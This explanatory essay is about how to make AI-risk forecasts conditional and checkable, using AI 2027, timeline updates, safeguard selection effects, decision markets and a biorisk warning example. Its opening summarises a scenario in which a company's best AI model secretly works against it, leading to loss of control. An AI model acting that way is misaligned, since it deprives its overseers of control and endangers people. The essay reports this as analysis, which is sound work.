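The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, so it might look like a conditional forecast. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and then finds signs that its best model is working against it. The company keeps racing in one ending and slows down in the other. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

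The team gave neither ending a probability. It finished the race ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It described the whole scenario as its best guess, wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and denied that it was recommending anything.

Readers paid most attention to the date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that its median estimates were somewhat later. When it published longer timelines soon afterwards, the Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article itself explained that extinction was one possible ending and that the new forecast had no date for it. By the end of January the project had published a post correcting common misunderstandings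 about its forecasts.

The team has also publicly assessed its own predictions. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They thought the section on early 2026, about automated coding, was accurate. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had also not risen as predicted, and they called this their biggest error.

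The same update showed that the authors had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Their supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, such as those imposed by governments, while some authors had assumed there would be none. They now make all their dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This is an improvement, but nobody will be able to test the dates if governments adopt something like Amodei's proposed waiting periods.

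In July 2026 the team also published a plan. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo came close to giving all three parts of a conditional forecast. The team puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with the plan, and that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

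"More likely than not" isn't a number, but if it means 60 percent, and loss of control counts as a catastrophe, then the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent with the plan and 60 percent without it. If the plan has a 10 percent chance of happening, the overall risk is (0.1 × 15) + (0.9 × 60), or about 56 percent. If the chance is 5 or 20 percent instead, the overall risk is about 58 or 51 percent. The overall figure hardly changes, so it would be a poor guide to whether the plan is worth pursuing. The 45-point difference the plan makes is much more useful, if the estimates are right.

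### The future that nobody sees

Such a gap is hard to check. If the banks take their precautions, nobody learns what would have happened without them, so a forecaster who announced a 30 percent risk when the true risk was 3 percent may never be caught.

Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation by running the same world twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI forecasters by copying a simulated world, changing one thing in the copy, such as giving a player 500 more gold, and comparing the forecasts with what happens in each version. In a small pilot, one such change made Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts much less accurate, while adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect. This suggests that a forecaster can be good at predicting the expected course of events but bad at predicting the effects of a change. A good record on ordinary forecasts is therefore weaker evidence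 that a conditional forecast is reliable than it seems.

### When safeguards are a sign of danger

A forecast for a world with safeguards also doesn't necessarily show what effect the safeguards have. Governments tend to act when a danger has become obvious, so the fact that they have acted is evidence of greater danger.

Suppose a new AI ability is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and that governments will probably find out which before they decide.

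| | Very dangerous | Slightly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safeguards | 50% | 4% |
| Risk with safeguards | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that governments adopt them | 90% | 10% |

The safeguards cut the risk from 50 to 20 percent if the ability is very dangerous, and from 4 to 1 percent if it is milder. But if governments adopt them, there is a 90 percent chance that the ability is very dangerous, and the risk is (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 1), or about 18 percent. If governments don't adopt them, there is a 90 percent chance that the ability is milder, and the risk is (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 4), or about 9 percent. An honest forecaster would have to report that the risk is about twice as high with safeguards as without. A reader who thought the safeguards caused this difference would oppose them.

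The useful comparison is between the risk if the safeguards are adopted whatever the danger turns out to be, which is 10.5 percent, and the risk if they are never adopted, which is 27 percent. To get these figures, a forecaster has to either ask what would happen if someone introduced the safeguards for an unrelated reason or keep the danger the same in both questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how to estimate the effect of safeguards. Participants first assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then considered the safeguards. The drop in their forecasts from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is therefore a fairly good estimate of what experts think the safeguards would achieve. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is harder to interpret, because an AI that passes a virology test years early is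 probably ahead in other ways too, and the experts may have been reacting to those as well.

### Headlines that drop the condition

The first news report of a warning may leave out a carefully stated condition. MIT Sloan's article on the Delphi study has the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds" and introduces the two scenarios only in the text below it. Leaving them out of the heading does little harm here, since five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations. It would matter more for a danger that precautions could nearly eliminate.

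Jacob Coxon warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as if it set a date. He asks editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to say near the top of the article whether a claim rests on an experiment, an expert's judgment or a hypothetical scenario. He also wants them to say whether a probability is someone's opinion or a model's output.

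Authors can't rely on editors to keep the condition in a warning, but they can make it harder to remove. An editor can easily shorten "There is a 30 percent risk of a major attack on the payment network unless banks act" to "30 percent risk of a major attack". It is harder to cut the remedy from "New bank checks would cut the risk of a major attack from 30 percent to 5". Saying that the recommended action works also makes a frightening message more persuasive.

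### Early signs, scores and markets

Authors can also make a warning easier to check by predicting events that would come before the harm, and giving dates for them. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. For example, the virology test showed within months that experts had underestimated how fast AI was improving, while the epidemic they were asked about may never happen.

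The best early signs are those that precautions don't suppress. If DNA companies screen their orders well, the number of attacks may stay at zero however dangerous AI becomes, but testers can still measure what a model is able to do. But checking an early sign tests only part of the warning. As Davila Montenegro points out, a trend in test scores can't show when a catastrophe will happen without an explanation of how the abilities being tested would lead to one.

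The simplest way to score forecasts of the harm itself is to count only the forecast for what people did, whether they acted or not, and cancel the other. This is a poor test of a single warning, but it can work for a long record. Suppose a forecaster publishes 200 warnings like the one about the payment network, and people act on 120 of them. If the figures are right, the harm should still happen in about 6 of those 120 cases, and in about 24 of the 80 where people ignored the warning. If the forecaster habitually exaggerates the danger of doing nothing, the harm would happen in fewer of the ignored cases than forecast, though that may also be because people ignored the less serious warnings.

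When forecasts influence a decision, a forecaster can also make an option look so bad that nobody chooses it, as in the example of the two traffic routes, and the forecast is then never tested. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes these as a separate prediction market for each option and a rule for choosing between the options based on the prices. If the rule is to always choose the option with the best forecast, traders sometimes have no reason to be honest.

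The remedy is to leave something to chance. Every option keeps some probability of being the one chosen, and the market raises the stakes on unlikely options to compensate. If the payment for a forecast is its normal score divided by the chance that the option is chosen, then:

expected payment = chance of the option × (score ÷ chance of the option) = score

A forecast about an option with a 5 percent chance of being chosen counts only one time in 20, but pays 20 times as much when it does, so traders can expect the same reward for honesty whichever option looks better.

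The drawback is that the government must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the precautions brought an average gain of $23 billion. A government that skipped them 5 percent of the time, to give traders a reason to bet honestly, would lose $1.15 billion on average. If the disaster then happened, the government would find it hard to justify having skipped them.

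People accept chance more easily in small, frequent decisions. A regulator that can inspect only some of a thousand banks each year could choose part of the list by lot. People would also have less reason to see an inspection as a sign of danger, because the draw would not depend on which banks were in trouble.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast a substitute for the outcome, so that the decision-maker can always choose the option that looks best instead of drawing lots. For AI misuse, the substitute might be how often professional testers can get past a proposed safeguard. A laboratory can measure this whether or not the government adopts the safeguard. The forecasts are useful only to the extent that the substitute predicts the harm.

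Finally, an author can record in advance what would count as prevention. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public register that would give each forecast's time period, place, probability, conditions and sources, and would keep provisional signals separate from verified facts. The register is only a proposal, and a very ambitious one, but a single author can do the same by putting a dated page online. For a warning, the page should also list what evidence would show that precautions had stopped an attack, and what evidence would show that the danger had been overestimated. Otherwise the author will be tempted to choose the evidence afterwards.

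### A vague warning, rewritten

One participant in the Delphi study wrote, "Even with safety measures in place, the potential for catastrophic misuse remains." Nobody could act on this statement or show that it was wrong, because it doesn't mention a particular harm, a date or a measure anyone could take. The participant was explaining a survey answer, so it would be unfair to expect much detail, but public warnings are often similarly vague.

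Someone could publish the following version in January 2027. The two risks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the 20 percent chance of action is invented.

> Experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 1.25 percent if AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That risk would fall to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept the weights of their most advanced models private and stopped users from getting round the models' restrictions, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. As of today, there is a 20 percent chance that both measures will be in force by the start of 2028. Allowing for that chance, the risk is about 1.1 percent if AI has this ability by then. Legislators can start with a law requiring DNA screening.

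The overall figure is (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 1.25) = 1.08 percent. The chance of action is low because companies such as Moonshot already publish the weights of strong models. The warning could alert an attacker to a missing protection, but it does not help anyone make a virus.

On the same day, the author should publish a page that makes the warning possible to check:

| Question | What the author records in advance |
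|---|---|
| Can AI really do this? | By September 2027, a supervised trial with a harmless virus will measure how many non-experts succeed with AI's help. A result below 10 percent means that the warning assumed far too much. |
| Are the measures in force? | Screening counts only if the law applies in the United States, the European Union and China, and sellers refuse at least nine in ten of the auditors' test orders. |
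| What would count as prevention? | Police confirm that a refused order or a blocked AI request stopped a serious attempt. |
| What would count against the warning? | No serious attempts come to light by the end of 2028, even through sellers that don't screen or models without restrictions. |

### If the epidemic does not come

There will very probably be no such epidemic in 2028. As in the example of the two theories, its absence would be almost no evidence about the danger, because there would be a 98.75 percent chance of no epidemic even if the experts' figure was right and nobody took the measures.

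The author's statement should therefore be mostly about the other evidence. With invented results, it might read:

> No human-caused epidemic killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. That was very likely whether or not the warning was right, so it is almost no evidence about the danger. In the trial, 8 percent of non-experts succeeded with AI's help. The assumption in the warning was half, which was much too high, and the figure of 1.25 percent never applied. The screening law took effect in November 2027, but some companies still publish the weights of their most advanced models, so only one of the two measures was in force. Police believe one refused order was part of a serious attempt. Screening may therefore have prevented an attack, but nobody knows whether that attack would have caused an epidemic. Legislators were drafting the law before the warning appeared, so the warning deserves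 at most part of the credit.

If the trial had instead found that half of non-experts could make the virus, and neither measure had been in force, the statement should explain that people had faced a risk of about 1.25 percent and that one year without an incident was no reason to think the risk was smaller. The author should set the date of the statement when publishing the warning and keep to it even if the results are embarrassing.
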